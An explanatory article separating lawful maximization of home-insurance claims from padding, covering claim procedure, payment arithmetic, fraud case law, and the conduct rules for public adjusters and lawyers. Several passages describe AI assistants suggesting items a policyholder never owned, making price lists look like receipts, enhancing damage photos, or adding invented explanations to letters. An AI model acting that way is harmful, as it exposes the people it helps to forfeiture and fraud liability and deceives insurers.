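# Lawful claim maximization and claim inflation in insurance claims drafted with AI

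## How a property claim is valued and prepared

A property insurance claim is a policyholder's request that an insurer pay for damage to a home, its contents or a vehicle. The policy is a contract that sets which causes of loss the insurer pays for and how the two sides price the damage. The policyholder does much of the work, which includes listing the damage, pricing it, and arguing when the insurer's figure looks low. Some people now give part of that work to an AI assistant, which here means a general chatbot or specialized tool built on a language model and used to prepare a claim.

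A homeowner with a burst pipe who types "get me the most you can for this claim" could be asking for either of two things. Claim maximization means seeking every payment owed under the policy on a true account of the loss. Claim inflation, or padding, means knowingly overstating a real loss by adding items, raising values or misdescribing the cause. People who advise policyholders use "maximize" freely in the lawful sense. For example, *Navigating Insurance Recovery After a Wildfire Disaster*, a tipsheet from the Los Angeles legal aid organization LAFLA, advises policyholders to maximize their recovery by giving notice, getting the whole policy, photographing everything, keeping receipts and itemizing lost belongings, none of which alters the facts of the loss.

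Honest policyholders can receive less than their policy would pay in two ways. Under-claiming means asking for less than the policy would pay, or not claiming at all. Underpayment means the insurer pays less than the policy owes on a claim. So when a claim is higher because it was drafted with an assistant, the extra may be money the policy owed, padding, or some of each, and the total alone won't show which.

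### From notice to proof of loss

PropertyCasualty360 (2022), a trade publication, goes clause by clause through the conditions of the HO-3, a standard form that many American insurers use for owner-occupied houses. Insurers vary the wording and state law overrides parts of it, but the order of events is much the same everywhere. (A motor claim mostly follows it too, with a repair shop in the place of the building contractor.)

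The homeowner starts by promptly notifying the insurer or its agent. The notice can be very short; LAFLA suggests saying only that wildfire conditions caused a loss on or about a given date. The homeowner must also protect the property from further damage and record the cost. Failing in these duties releases the insurer from paying only if the failure prejudices it, for instance by leaving it unable to establish the damage. In California, the insurer has 15 calendar days to acknowledge the notice, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Guide for Adjusting Property Claims in California After a Major Disaster* (2026), and must supply forms and reasonable assistance.

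Next the insurer usually sends an adjuster, who investigates the claim and works out what the insurer owes. The inspection should produce a scope of loss, which lists what the event damaged and the work needed to fix it. But in the California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Claims Guide* (2023), an adjuster who is short of time may "scope the loss", which means taking a brief look and returning later for a second visit. A homeowner who doesn't know this could mistake a partial list for the complete one.

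The estimate puts a price on each line of the scope. USAA, an insurer, tells customers that the adjuster works from a current price list for materials and from local labor costs. Belongings need a separate inventory, which under the HO-3 must show the quantity, description, actual cash value and amount of loss, with bills and receipts attached. NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, recommends going through every room and making this list before any disaster. Owners who wait until afterward have to reconstruct it from memory. California partly waives the inventory requirement. When a declared emergency destroys a furnished home, the insurer must offer at least 60% of the contents limit, up to $350,000, without an itemized claim. The insurer may ask the owner to attest that the contents were worth at least that much. An owner who lost more can still file the full inventory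 and claim the rest.

This material goes into the proof of loss, the formal statement of the loss and the amount claimed. Under the HO-3, the homeowner signs and swears to it and sends it within 60 days of the insurer's request. After a declared emergency in California, the insurer may not demand it until 100 days after the loss. The proof of loss covers the time and cause of loss, everyone's interest in the property, other insurance, repair estimates, the inventory and receipts for additional living expenses. The insurer can also examine the homeowner under oath. The figures are a working draft until the homeowner swears to the proof of loss, which makes them the homeowner's sworn statements even if someone else or an AI drafted them.

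### What the insurer owes, and when

Replacement cost is the price today of repairing damaged property or replacing it with new property of like kind and quality. Actual cash value is usually replacement cost minus depreciation for age and wear. The deductible is the part of the loss that the policyholder bears. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under a given coverage. A sublimit is a lower cap within that limit for one class of property, such as jewelry.

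Under an HO-3, the insurer pays replacement cost for the building and actual cash value for belongings. IRMI's *Homeowners Policy Special Form 3* notes that an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) can change the basis for belongings. Carpeting and household appliances are also covered at actual cash value, even when they are attached to the house.

For the building, the money normally comes in two parts:

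*First payment = replacement cost − depreciation − deductible*

*Final payment = the lower of replacement cost and the amount actually spent − deductible − first payment*

The limit caps the two payments combined, and if the second line is negative, there is no final payment. If the homeowner spends the full replacement cost and the total stays within the limit, the second line equals the depreciation that the insurer subtracted in the first. This is recoverable depreciation, the part of replacement cost that the insurer holds back until the repair or replacement is done. A homeowner who deposits the first check and never reports the finished repair doesn't receive it.

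If the policyholder spends less than expected on the replacement, the insurer pays a smaller holdback. In PropertyCasualty360's example, a kitchen expected to cost $50,000 to replace costs $45,000 because materials were on sale, and the insurer bases its payment on the lower figure. Under a policy that covers only actual cash value, the insurer pays no holdback. The Texas Department of Insurance gives the example of a ten-year-old roof insured with a $2,000 deductible, for which the insurer pays $8,000 under a replacement-cost policy and might pay $5,000 under an actual-cash-value policy.

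Several conditions in the HO-3 move these numbers:

- The owner must carry insurance of at least 80% of the building's full replacement cost. Below that, the insurer pays the greater of the actual cash value and a reduced share of the repair cost. With $300,000 of cover on a house that would cost $450,000 to rebuild, the share is 300/360, or about 83%.
- If the repair costs less than $5,000 and also less than 5% of the insurance on the building, the insurer pays in full without waiting for the work.
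- A homeowner can settle for actual cash value first and claim the rest later, but must tell the insurer of the intention to repair within 180 days of the loss.

The timetable also depends on state law. California gives policyholders at least 12 months from the first actual-cash-value payment to collect full replacement cost, and at least 36 months after a declared emergency. Florida's *Homeowners' policies; offer of replacement cost coverage and law and ordinance coverage* (Florida Senate, 2025) requires the insurer to pay at least actual cash value minus the deductible up front, and the rest as the work proceeds. If the house is a total loss, the insurer may not withhold any of the payment.

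Building codes can raise the cost of a repair, since an old house may need new wiring or a different roof before an inspector will pass the work. The HO-3's replacement cost excludes these upgrades, except where its separate ordinance-or-law coverage applies. California requires replacement-cost home policies to include at least 10% of the dwelling limit for this coverage, on top of that limit. Florida law treats a policy as including 25% unless the buyer refuses it in writing.

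### Offer, supplement and dispute

Once a California insurer has proof of the claim, it has 40 days to accept or deny it in whole or in part. It must give written reasons for any denial, and if it needs more time, it must send an update every 30 days. A homeowner who thinks the offer is too low can submit their own written estimate. If that estimate for necessary repairs exceeds the insurer's, the insurer must pay the difference, name a contractor who will do the work properly at the insurer's price, or reasonably adjust the homeowner's estimate and give them a copy of the adjusted version.

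A supplement is a request for further payment on the same claim, for damage or costs discovered after the first estimate. Sometimes the discovery comes years later. OPPAGA's *Public Adjuster Representation in Citizens Property Insurance Corporation Claims Extends the Time* (2010), from the Florida Legislature's research office, gives the example of an owner who repaired a hurricane-damaged roof in 2004 and found mildew on the ceiling near the same spot in 2009.

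If the two sides still disagree, they can turn to mediation, appraisal or court. In mediation, a neutral third party helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Appraisal is binding but settles only the amount of the loss, so it cannot resolve a dispute over whether the policy covers the damage. Under the HO-3, either side may demand appraisal. Each side then names a competent and impartial appraiser within 20 days, the two appraisers choose an umpire, and any two of the three can set the amount. Each side pays its own appraiser and half of the other expenses. After a government-declared disaster in California, neither side can compel the other to take part in appraisal. The HO-3 allows two years from the date of loss to sue. California's statutory fire policy allows 12 months, or 24 after a declared emergency.

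### Who prepares the figures

OPPAGA distinguishes adjusters by whom they work for. Company adjusters are the insurer's employees. Independent adjusters are contractors, but the insurer hires them and they act on its behalf. Public adjusters are licensed to prepare and negotiate claims for policyholders, usually for a percentage of the payment. Building contractors also supply estimates, often for work they hope to do themselves.

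AI assistants are a new source of help with insurance claims. In August 2026, the research firm J.D. Power found that 29% of American auto and home insurance customers were using AI for insurance tasks, from shopping for a policy to checking coverage before a claim, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto and Home Insurance Consumers Getting Used to Using AI* (2026). CollisionWeek's *J.D. Power Finds Nearly One-Third of Insurance Customers Use AI to Research* (2026) reported that 13% said they had used AI to process a claim. Customers in the study used insurers' own tools as well as outside chatbots, so the share who got claim help from an assistant with no tie to the insurer is probably smaller.

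| Stage | What an AI assistant can do | What the policyholder must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find coverages, exclusions and deadlines in the policy; draft the message | The complete policy with endorsements; the date and cause of loss |
| Inspection and scope | Prompt room by room for missing items; suggest questions for the adjuster | What was there, and what the event damaged |
| Estimate and inventory | Look up prices; compare two estimates line by line; check the depreciation arithmetic | Age, condition and quality of each item |
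| Proof of loss | Fill in the form from the inventory; flag gaps | A careful reading, and the oath |
| Offer and supplement | Draft a letter that cites the relevant clause; list work absent from the insurer's estimate | Invoices, contractors' estimates, photographs of newly found damage |
| Dispute | Draft an appraisal demand or a complaint to the regulator | A check of every citation |

The table includes the last entry because people already use these tools to appeal denied claims, and Bailey's *Clean Look, Costly Flaws* describes court filings that cite invented cases. The most delicate task in the table is prompting for missing items. Asking "Was there a rug in this room?" helps a tired person remember a rug, but saying "Claims like yours usually include a rug" can lead the same person to list one that never existed. A price lookup has a similar weakness, because the price is only as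 accurate as the description the policyholder typed in.

### Why two honest estimates differ

Much of the disagreement starts with scope. One estimator may open the wall and find wet insulation where another saw only a stain, or they may disagree about whether to repair or replace a cabinet. Matching rules add to the disagreement. California requires that when replacement items don't match in quality, color or size, the insurer replace everything in the damaged area to give a "reasonably uniform appearance". Two competent people can disagree about where the damaged area stops, so one may include a single cabinet door and the other a whole kitchen.

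Prices also differ between the insurer's list and a contractor's bid. The list gives a current local figure, while the bid reflects one firm's costs and how busy it is that month. California insurers must take reasonable steps to verify that their figures represent the local market, which reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

Estimators can also disagree about depreciation. LAFLA describes actual cash value in one passage as current market value and in another as the cost of repair less physical depreciation, and the two could differ widely for an old house. California's statute uses the second meaning. It allows depreciation only on components that normally need replacing during the life of the structure, and the state's rules exclude labor from depreciation. An estimator who depreciates the whole installed price of a roof will reach a lower first payment than one who depreciates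 only the shingles. If the policy covers replacement cost and the owner finishes the repair, this disagreement affects only when the money arrives, but an owner with actual-cash-value coverage never recovers the difference. Disagreements over scope and price change the total under either kind of policy.

The honest value of a loss is therefore a range, often a wide one, and a policyholder who argues for the top of it is maximizing the claim. They can argue about whether the tile should match across the room or whose labor rate is realistic, but not about the age of the roof, the grade of the old tile or whether the rug existed, because they either know these facts or can say they don't. The legal test for fraud depends largely on whether the policyholder knowingly misstated facts of this kind, and a high estimate alone does not meet it.

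## What policies, statutes and courts treat as fraud

Many American property policies contain a concealment-or-fraud clause, which lets the insurer refuse to pay a policyholder who lies about a claim. The law firm Debevoise, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), says that under the usual wording a policyholder loses all cover under the policy for committing fraud in a claim, making "any false statements", or deliberately hiding or misstating a material fact.

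Courts read clauses about "any false statements" more narrowly than their literal wording, which would cover a homeowner who wrote 2019 for a carpet laid in 2018. Rivkin Radler's *Insureds' Materially False Statements Can Doom Insurance Coverage for Their Claims*, a law-firm column, quotes a federal court's version of the New York test, which requires the insurer to show that the policyholder "willfully made a false and material statement under oath with the intent to defraud".

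After a pipe bursts, a homeowner lists her polypropylene hall rug as hand-knotted wool. The statement is false, and she knows it because she bought the rug. It is material, meaning that it matters to the insurer's handling of the claim, because the price depends on the fiber. She also intends to deceive, because she wants the insurer to pay for wool. If she honestly misremembers the rug, the statement is still false and material, but the insurer has no fraud defense and can only correct the price.

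The insurer bears the burden of proving fraud. In *Magie v Preferred Mut. Ins. Co.*, a New York court noted that incorrect information is not necessarily fraud, and that an insurer alleging fraud must offer proof of intent. Materiality is usually a question for the jury, or for the judge in a trial without one, unless the insurer's evidence of materiality is clear and almost uncontradicted.

English law sets a slightly lower threshold for the policyholder's state of mind. In *Danepoint Ltd v Underwriting Insurance Ltd* (2005), the High Court quoted the definition from an earlier shipping case, *The Aegeon*, under which a claim is fraudulent if the policyholder knows that the loss was smaller than the one claimed, or is reckless about whether it was. Reckless here means not caring whether the statement is true. Someone who signs a document that software wrote could realistically be reckless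 in this sense.

Lying in a claim can also be a crime. Section 176.05 of New York's Penal Law (New York State Senate, *Insurance fraud; defined*) covers anyone who, "knowingly and with intent to defraud", presents a written statement in support of a claim, has someone else present it, or prepares it believing that it will reach an insurer. Debevoise cites the statute as an example of state laws against knowingly false statements to insurers. The statement need not be sworn. *Insurance Fraud; Definition of Terms* (Justia, 2019) defines "statement" to include invoices and estimates of property damage as well as proofs of loss, so a dishonest repair estimate can be enough.

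Every fraudulent insurance act in New York is at least a class A misdemeanor, according to FindLaw's *Insurance fraud in the fifth degree*. Under *N.Y. Penal Law Section 176.20*, as reproduced by Public.Law, it is a class D felony if the person wrongfully takes or attempts to take more than $3,000. Lying to obtain $4,000 is therefore a felony even if the adjuster catches the lie and the insurer pays nothing.

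### Opinions of value and statements of fact

The cost of replacing a roof next spring, unlike the roof's age, is a prediction, and two honest roofers would make it differently. In *Azzato v Allstate Ins. Co* (2012), the New York Appellate Division quoted a 1926 decision, which said courts had taken care not to let insurers use the fraud clause when the false statements "were matters of opinion honestly, although mistakenly, held by the assured".

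The protection depends on the word "honestly". A policyholder who thinks a sofa was worth $800 and writes $3,000 has misreported her own opinion. A 2020 New York appeals ruling, quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, allows an insurer to void the policy if the insured claimed for property they never had or put a "false and fraudulent value" on property they did have.

In *Magnano v. Allegany*, the trial court dismissed a homeowner's suit over water damage, partly because his claim included replacements for cabinets that the water hadn't touched. A New York appeals court reversed the dismissal. It found that the gap between his contractor's estimate and the insurer's was not "so grossly excessive as to constitute false swearing", and that neither the contractor's estimate nor the proof of loss specified an amount for the undamaged cabinets. According to the trade magazine Rough Notes, the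 insurer had shown a disparity between two estimates but had not established fraudulent intent.

This is sensible because, where a matching rule like California's applies, the insurer may owe for an undamaged cabinet that no longer matches the cabinets around it. Including an undamaged item in a claim is therefore not a lie in itself, but writing that the water damaged it would be.

*Azzato* had the opposite outcome. After a fire at a house he rented out, Raymond Azzato sent the insurer a store document that listed the appliances at prices well above what he had paid. He argued that it was only an estimate, made after the fire, of what replacing them would cost. But someone had made it look like a receipt from the day he bought them, and the New York Appellate Division found intent to deceive in both the document's format and its prices. If he had sent an honestly labeled list of current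 prices, the insurer would have had to argue about whether the prices were right.

An AI assistant can turn a price list into a convincing store receipt in seconds, and it can alter photographs just as quickly. Debevoise shows photographs of minor car and water damage next to AI-enhanced versions in which the damage looks much worse. A photograph is a statement about how the damage looked, so the rule for opinions doesn't protect a claimant who submits an enhanced one.

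### When the gap itself is evidence

Policyholders rarely admit to an intent to defraud, so courts have to infer it. New York's main authority is *Saks & Co. v. Continental Insurance Co.*, a 1968 decision of the state's highest court. Under *Saks*, overvaluation raises a presumption of fraud that strengthens as the excess grows. The presumption becomes conclusive when the amount claimed and the loss proved are grossly disparate and the policyholder's explanation is "so unreasonable or fantastic that it is inescapable that fraud has occurred".

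In *Latha Rest. Corp. v Tower Ins. Co* (2007), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal, without a trial, of a diner's suit over a claim about 2.4 times the loss it could show. The diner's proof of loss counted some items twice, included property in which the diner had no insurable interest (no financial stake that insurance could protect), and claimed for debris removal that the diner later admitted it never paid for. Even after crediting those items, the court found only $275,000 of demonstrated loss, with nearly $400,000 more unexplained. The court added that the diner had also refused to give the insurer information it needed, and that this breach of the policy's cooperation clause was enough on its own to defeat coverage.

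None of these decisions sets a ratio, whether 2.4 or any other, above which a claim becomes fraudulent. The size of the gap is evidence about what the policyholder knew. A large gap between two estimates can have an honest explanation, such as rot that a contractor found after opening a wall, but even a small one can be a lie if the policyholder claimed for a sofa that never existed. An honest policyholder with a high claim can protect themselves by keeping a record of where each figure came from.

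### High opening figures in England

English judges have dealt more directly with the policyholder who asks for more than he expects to get. The leading case is *Orakpo v Barclays Insurance Services and Another*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1994. Cicutti (1994) reported in the *Independent* article *When a claim turns to fraud* that Ifeluma Orakpo had divided a London house into bedsits and claimed £250,000 for flood, storm and vandalism damage in and after 1987. He said the house had been in good condition in 1985, but the local council had served a repairs notice on it that year.

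Orakpo lost, but the judges accepted that some inflation for negotiation was tolerable. Lord Justice Hoffmann said that a court should not readily infer fraud from a doubtful or even exaggerated claim. Where nothing is hidden and the insurer's adjuster can judge the loss as well as the policyholder can, the policyholder may be "merely putting forward a starting figure for negotiation". The court didn't say how high that figure could go. The insurer's solicitor told Cicutti that a fraudulent exaggeration would be easy to recognize but difficult to describe.

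*Danepoint* gives a better description, because the judge had to apply the idea to two exaggerated claims from one fire in a London building divided into 13 flats. The owner claimed for repairs and lost rent. For the repairs, it submitted builders' invoices for £60,000 when the insurer's adjuster thought that only about £7,500 of work had been done. The judge called this a "try-on" but did not find fraud, because the bills were interim, there was some evidence of materials bought for the job, and everyone knew that the adjuster would inspect the work before authorizing any further payment.

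The rent claim was fraudulent. The owner first claimed about £59,000 in lost rent, saying that almost every flat had been empty since the day of the fire. But the adjuster kept meeting tenants in the building, and on later visits saw lights going on and off in the evenings. The claim included rent from a tenant who had never moved out or stopped paying. Only the owner's side had the rent records, and it never produced any for the period after the fire.

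The High Court concluded from this that exaggeration is easier to excuse when the value is a matter of opinion and the adjuster can check it, and much harder to excuse when the value ought to be clear-cut and the policyholder controls the information. The repair ruling looks generous, since the invoices were for eight times what the adjuster saw and the judge himself put them at the edge of credibility. The distinction still suits home claims well, because an adjuster can price drywall but has to take the homeowner's word for what was in the closet.

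An American policyholder should be careful about relying on *Orakpo*. A high opening figure is appropriate in a letter that argues for a particular contractor's estimate, but a sworn proof of loss should include only figures the policyholder believes.

### What a lie costs

In *Galloway v. Guardian Royal Exchange*, an English case that *Danepoint* relies on, the policyholder had a valid claim for just over £16,000. He added £2,000 for a computer that did not exist and lost the whole £18,000. Lord Woolf reasoned that only the policyholder normally knows the facts of a loss, so the insurer depends on the policyholder's good faith to value the claim.

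Forfeiture also serves as a deterrent. As Sir Roger Parker pointed out in *Orakpo*, a liar who could always fall back on the honest part of the claim could present a substantially fraudulent one without penalty. On Galloway's figures, a policyholder who faces forfeiture gains £2,000 if the lie works and loses £16,000 if it fails. Leaving aside conscience and prosecution, the lie is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below one in nine.

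Parliament put the rule into section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015*. The insurer is not liable to pay a fraudulent claim and can recover anything it has already paid on it. It can also treat the policy as having ended at the time of the fraudulent act, keep the premiums, and refuse liability for anything that happens afterward. Ending the policy does not affect losses from before that date. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a policyholder who makes a genuine claim in January and adds an invented item in March. The insurer can treat the policy as having ended in March, and it does not have to pay any of the claim, including the genuine part made in January.

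In the United States, the effect of fraud on a claim depends largely on the wording of the policy's fraud clause. Azzato lost his entire claim for misrepresenting the appliance prices. His wife, Tricia Williamson, was also insured under the policy, and the clause excluded only a person "who has concealed or misrepresented any material fact". The insurer had no evidence that she knew about the false receipt, so she kept her rights under the policy. She couldn't recover for the house because she didn't own any of it, but she could pursue a claim for an antique dining room set.

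Debevoise reports that insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse only the inflated part when their proof of fraud is not definitive. One reason is that it is hard to prove deliberate deception rather than a mistake, an ambiguity or "aggressive estimating". Another is that refusing everything to someone with a real loss risks a bad-faith lawsuit, which can expose the insurer to damages beyond the policy. Regulators and customers may also react badly, especially if some of the flagged claims turn out to be legitimate. Where the signs of fraud are strong, insurers may deny the whole claim as a deterrent, and in repeated clear cases they consider referring the matter to law enforcement.

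Insurers sometimes pay the honest amount of a padded claim because fraud can be hard or expensive to prove, but the policyholder has no right to that payment.

### Lies told in support of a valid claim

Some lies don't increase what the insurer owes. A homeowner with a covered leak might say he was at work all afternoon when he was asleep upstairs, because he worries that the truth sounds careless. If the insurer owed the money either way, should he lose the claim because he lied?

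In *Claflin v. Commonwealth Insurance Co.* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a policyholder who knowingly lies under oath about a material fact can forfeit his claim even if he did not intend to cheat the insurer. William Murphy had bought the stock of a dry-goods store in St. Paul and told a credit agency that he had paid $35,484.20 for it in cash and securities. A fire damaged the goods later that month. When the insurers examined Murphy under oath, he lied about how he had paid. There was evidence that he did so only to stay consistent with what he had told the credit agency, not to cheat the insurers.

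His side argued that the answers were material only as evidence and had no effect on what the insurers owed. They said that exaggerating a loss invites the insurer to pay money it doesn't owe, but lying about a side matter for personal reasons does the insurer no harm. The Court called this position untenable. Murphy's ownership of the goods was in dispute, so the insurers had a right to true answers to every question that bore on it. The law presumes an intent to deceive when someone knowingly makes a false statement that is material, because nobody can claim they didn't expect to be believed. Murphy's motive made no difference, and the false answers barred recovery under all three policies.

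Four years earlier, the Circuit Court, D. Maine, had been less strict. In *Shaw and Others v. The Scottish Commercial Insurance Company*, it held that a willfully false statement did not forfeit a policy when the statement could not harm the insurer by deceiving it. The policy's wording on "fraud or attempt at fraud" was almost the same as that in two of Murphy's policies. *Claflin* carries more authority, but insurance law is now mostly state law, and state courts may choose whether to follow it.

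The argument that failed for Murphy's side succeeded in England, in the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). Water had flooded a ship's engine room and ruined the main engine, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. They told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had reported an alarm sounding at noon, which nobody could investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. The crew had not said this. Brick Court Chambers (2016), a group of London barristers, describes the statement as essentially speculation about whether an alarm had sounded. The owners wanted to strengthen the claim, speed up payment and draw attention away from any defects for which they might be responsible. The trial judge found that the policy covered the flood anyway, but that the lie forfeited the claim.

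The Supreme Court reversed this by four to one. Lord Sumption, in the leading judgment, called such a statement a collateral lie, meaning a lie that turns out to be irrelevant to the policyholder's right to recover. He reasoned that the rule against fraudulent claims exists to deter people from taking money that the insurer doesn't owe, and a collateral lie gains the policyholder nothing because the insurer owed the money all along. A lie should therefore forfeit a claim only if it is relevant to whether the claim is recoverable on the facts as the court eventually finds them.

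Among the other judges in the majority, Lord Clarke thought it made little sense to bar a claim for a collateral lie told before a lawsuit began but not for one told afterward. Lord Hughes considered losing the whole claim out of proportion to the wrong, since a liar who is found out will suffer in other ways. He also pointed out that Parliament had left the question open in the 2015 Act. Clyde & Co's *Fraudulent Devices* (2016) notes that the Act doesn't define a fraudulent claim.

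Lord Mance dissented. He had written the earlier test in *The Aegeon*, under which a lie counted if it would have given the policyholder's prospects a "not insignificant" improvement. He was willing to raise that to a significant improvement, but he would still have judged the lie at the time the policyholder told it. There are good reasons to judge it then. An insurer has to decide whether to pay before any court has found the facts, and a lie can affect that decision. The shipowners were trying to steer the insurers away from an inquiry that might have gone against them, and it was only by luck that the lie turned out to be irrelevant.

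Soyer (2016), in *Case Comment*, wrote that *Versloot* shocked the market because people had assumed the opposite for over a decade. CPB Law's *fraudulent devices and collateral lies* quotes a director of the Association of British Insurers, who complained that the decision "flies in the face" of efforts to crack down on fraudsters. The majority seems right that losing €3.2 million is too harsh a penalty for one irrelevant lie. But the decision is little use to anyone deciding whether to lie, because policyholders find out whether a lie was collateral only at the end of the claim.

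The homeowner who said he was at work would probably recover in England if his whereabouts made no difference to coverage. Under *Claflin*, he could recover nothing if the insurer's question was relevant to its investigation and he knew his answer was false. An AI assistant makes it easier to include this kind of false statement by accident, because when asked to make a letter more persuasive, it can add a tidy explanation that the policyholder never gave.

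### What the insurer owes in return

Insurers also have duties in a claim, and it is proper for a policyholder to hold them to those duties. Most states have adopted some version of the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, a model law from NAIC, the regulators' association. The unfair practices it lists, as quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, include failing to adopt reasonable standards for prompt investigation and settlement, failing to respond reasonably promptly to communications about a claim, and refusing to pay "without conducting a reasonable investigation based upon all available information".

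California's claims regulations are more specific. They require the insurer to tell a policyholder about every benefit, coverage and time limit in the policy that may apply to the claim. They also prohibit the insurer from making unreasonably low settlement offers. When judging an offer, the state's insurance commissioner considers, among other things, whether the insurer took account of the evidence the claimant submitted.

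These rules describe much of what an assistant can properly do in a dispute, none of which requires a false statement. It can draft a letter asking which coverages apply, or one asking how the insurer priced the drywall, with a contractor's higher bid enclosed. It can also help the policyholder reject a first offer and keep asking for more as long as there are grounds to dispute the amount.

A low offer does not entitle a policyholder to pad a claim, though, and neither does the expectation that the insurer will cut whatever they ask for. Under *Orakpo*, policyholders have a little room to overstate matters of opinion but none to overstate facts. The remedies for an unfair offer, as already described, are a competing estimate, a complaint to the regulator, appraisal or a lawsuit.

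### A false detail from an AI assistant

Suppose a homeowner tells an AI assistant that a leak ruined her living-room furniture, and the assistant drafts an inventory that lists a leather sofa when hers was vinyl. She signs the proof of loss and sends it in.

None of the decisions above involved an AI assistant, so they can only be applied by analogy. The closest American case is *Latha*, in which the diner tried to blame the public adjuster who had prepared its claim. The New York Appellate Division rejected that argument. Under agency law, the adjuster's statements bound the diner because he had acted within his authority. The diner had also signed the sworn proof of loss itself and stood to benefit most from its contents.

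The agency argument fits software badly, since a chatbot is a tool and not a person with authority to act. The rest of the reasoning applies without much change. The homeowner swore to the inventory, and the money would go to her. She may even be worse placed than the diner, because there is no professional whose dishonesty could explain the error. The New York Appellate Division's *Chubb & Son, Inc. v. Consoli* (2001) arose from the conviction of a public adjuster who had inflated claims to increase his own percentage fee, and a policyholder in his hands could at least point to his motive. (Paid representatives have duties of their own, under separate rules.)

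The homeowner is responsible for the statement, but whether she committed fraud depends on what she knew. If she noticed the word "leather" and left it in, she made a knowingly false statement, even though software wrote it first. If she read the list carefully and missed the word, she made a mistake. The insurer then owes her for a vinyl sofa, and under *Magie* it still has to prove intent before it can refuse the rest of the claim.

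A homeowner who signs a claim without reading it is a hard case. In *Danepoint*, a director of the company that owned the flats signed the rent schedule as a "true and just account of our loss" to the best of the company's knowledge and belief. He cannot have known whether it was right. The people who supplied and passed on the figures each said they hadn't checked them either. The High Court found the claim deliberately false, and added that it was at the very least reckless, which is enough for fraud in England. A homeowner who swears to forty lines of AI output she never read is in a similar position, although in *Danepoint* the adjuster had also warned the owner for months that the schedule was wrong.

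New York courts require willful intent, so the same homeowner has a better argument there, though it weakens as the number of errors grows. A mistake about one sofa looks like carelessness, but twenty upgraded items that double the claim could trigger the *Saks* presumption. The homeowner would then have to argue that "the AI wrote it" is a reasonable explanation, and *Latha* suggests that a court may not accept that from someone who signed under oath.

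Her conversation with the assistant could settle whether this was an honest mistake. The record supports her if she typed "vinyl" and the draft came back with "leather", but it supports the insurer if she typed "make the furniture sound more expensive".

If she finds the error after sending the form, she should correct it in writing at once, because an innocent mistake about a sofa can become a fraudulent claim if she knowingly lets the insurer go on believing it. Allstate's clause in *Azzato* covered concealment "before or after a loss", and in *The Aegeon* Lord Mance thought that dishonestly keeping up a claim that began honestly should count as fraud too.

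## Rules for those who prepare claims for others

Public adjusters and lawyers are paid to represent policyholders, and the rules of both professions forbid them to lie for their clients. An AI assistant that drafts a claim does some of the same work, but it has no license and belongs to no professional body.

### What a public adjuster owes each side

NAIC, the regulators' association, publishes a Public Adjuster Licensing Model Act, first adopted in 2005, which a state can adopt, change or ignore. NAIC's *2025 Spring National Meeting Synopsis* (2025) records that the association adopted amendments on March 26, 2025. The amendments deal with unlicensed adjusters, contractors who also act as adjusters on the same claim, improper transfers of policy rights, and excessive fees. NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force* (2024) contains the amended text that a working group approved in July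 2024. Trade groups and some regulators were still proposing changes that October, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

Under the July 2024 text of the model act, a public adjuster must "serve with objectivity and complete loyalty the interest of his client alone". Objectivity and loyalty conflict when a client wants to list a rug she never owned. The model act has no rule for reconciling them, but a state can revoke the license of an adjuster who commits insurance fraud or uses dishonest practices, so loyalty doesn't justify listing the rug. Adjusters must also turn down claims beyond their competence and get the client's consent before settling.

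One new rule forbids an adjuster to "advertise or infer damage" before someone has finished inspecting the property. It appears alongside rules on soliciting clients, but the same caution makes sense for a chatbot, which usually has only the homeowner's text and photos to work from.

The misrepresentation rule in the model act's list of ethical requirements covers only false statements to clients. Honesty toward the insurer is required only through the fraud laws and the grounds for losing a license. In its *Code of Conduct* (2015), the National Association of Public Insurance Adjusters (NAPIA), a trade body, bars members from making a misrepresentation "of any kind" to policyholders or insurers, and asks them to be fair to both. The ban has no exception for trivial falsehoods or for negotiation, but it doesn't specify whether an optimistic estimate is a misrepresentation. In a letter to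 NAIC, NAPIA (2023) claimed that the model act had codified its ethical requirements, although the act's list omits the sentence about insurers.

Licensing also gives the client and the regulator someone to hold responsible. The model act requires adjusters to keep records of each claim for five years and to post a $20,000 bond, which a state can draw on for people harmed by an adjuster's errors or fraud.

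### Florida's limits on selling and fees

Florida's section 626.854, *“Public adjuster” defined; prohibitions* (Florida Senate, 2025), is much more detailed than the model act. For home claims, an adjuster may solicit customers only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., Monday to Saturday. The statute treats an advertisement as deceptive if it invites people to claim when they have no covered damage, offers them an inducement to claim, or tells them that claiming carries "no risk". A homeowner has at least 10 days to cancel the contract without penalty, and sometimes longer after a declared emergency.

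The adjuster must give the client an itemized estimate within 60 days, with unit prices for materials and labor, and show it to the insurer or the state on request. This makes vague padding harder, because a false total requires false line items that others can check.

The fee limits depend on how much the adjuster could have contributed:

| Money the insurer pays | Most the adjuster can charge |
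|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 20% |
| Claim from a declared emergency, made within a year of the declaration | 10% |
| Reopened or supplemental claim | 20% of the new money only, or 10% where the emergency limit applies |
| Full policy limit for a coverage, paid or promised soon after the loss or the contract | 1% |
| Anything paid or agreed in writing before the contract | 0% |

"Soon" here means within 14 days of the loss or 10 days of the contract, whichever is later. The adjuster can't take a percentage of the deductible, and needs a separate agreement to take a percentage of additional living expenses.

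Florida also disciplines public adjusters who break its statute on false insurance claims, according to *Disciplinary guidelines for public adjusters and public adjuster apprentices*, as reproduced by Public.Law. In its *Compliance Information*, the state's regulator, the Florida Department of Financial Services, reminds all adjusters, including those who work for insurers, to put fair and honest treatment of the claimant above their own interests.

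### What a lawyer may say in a negotiation

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer acting for a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The lawyer also may not withhold a material fact when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting the client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure.

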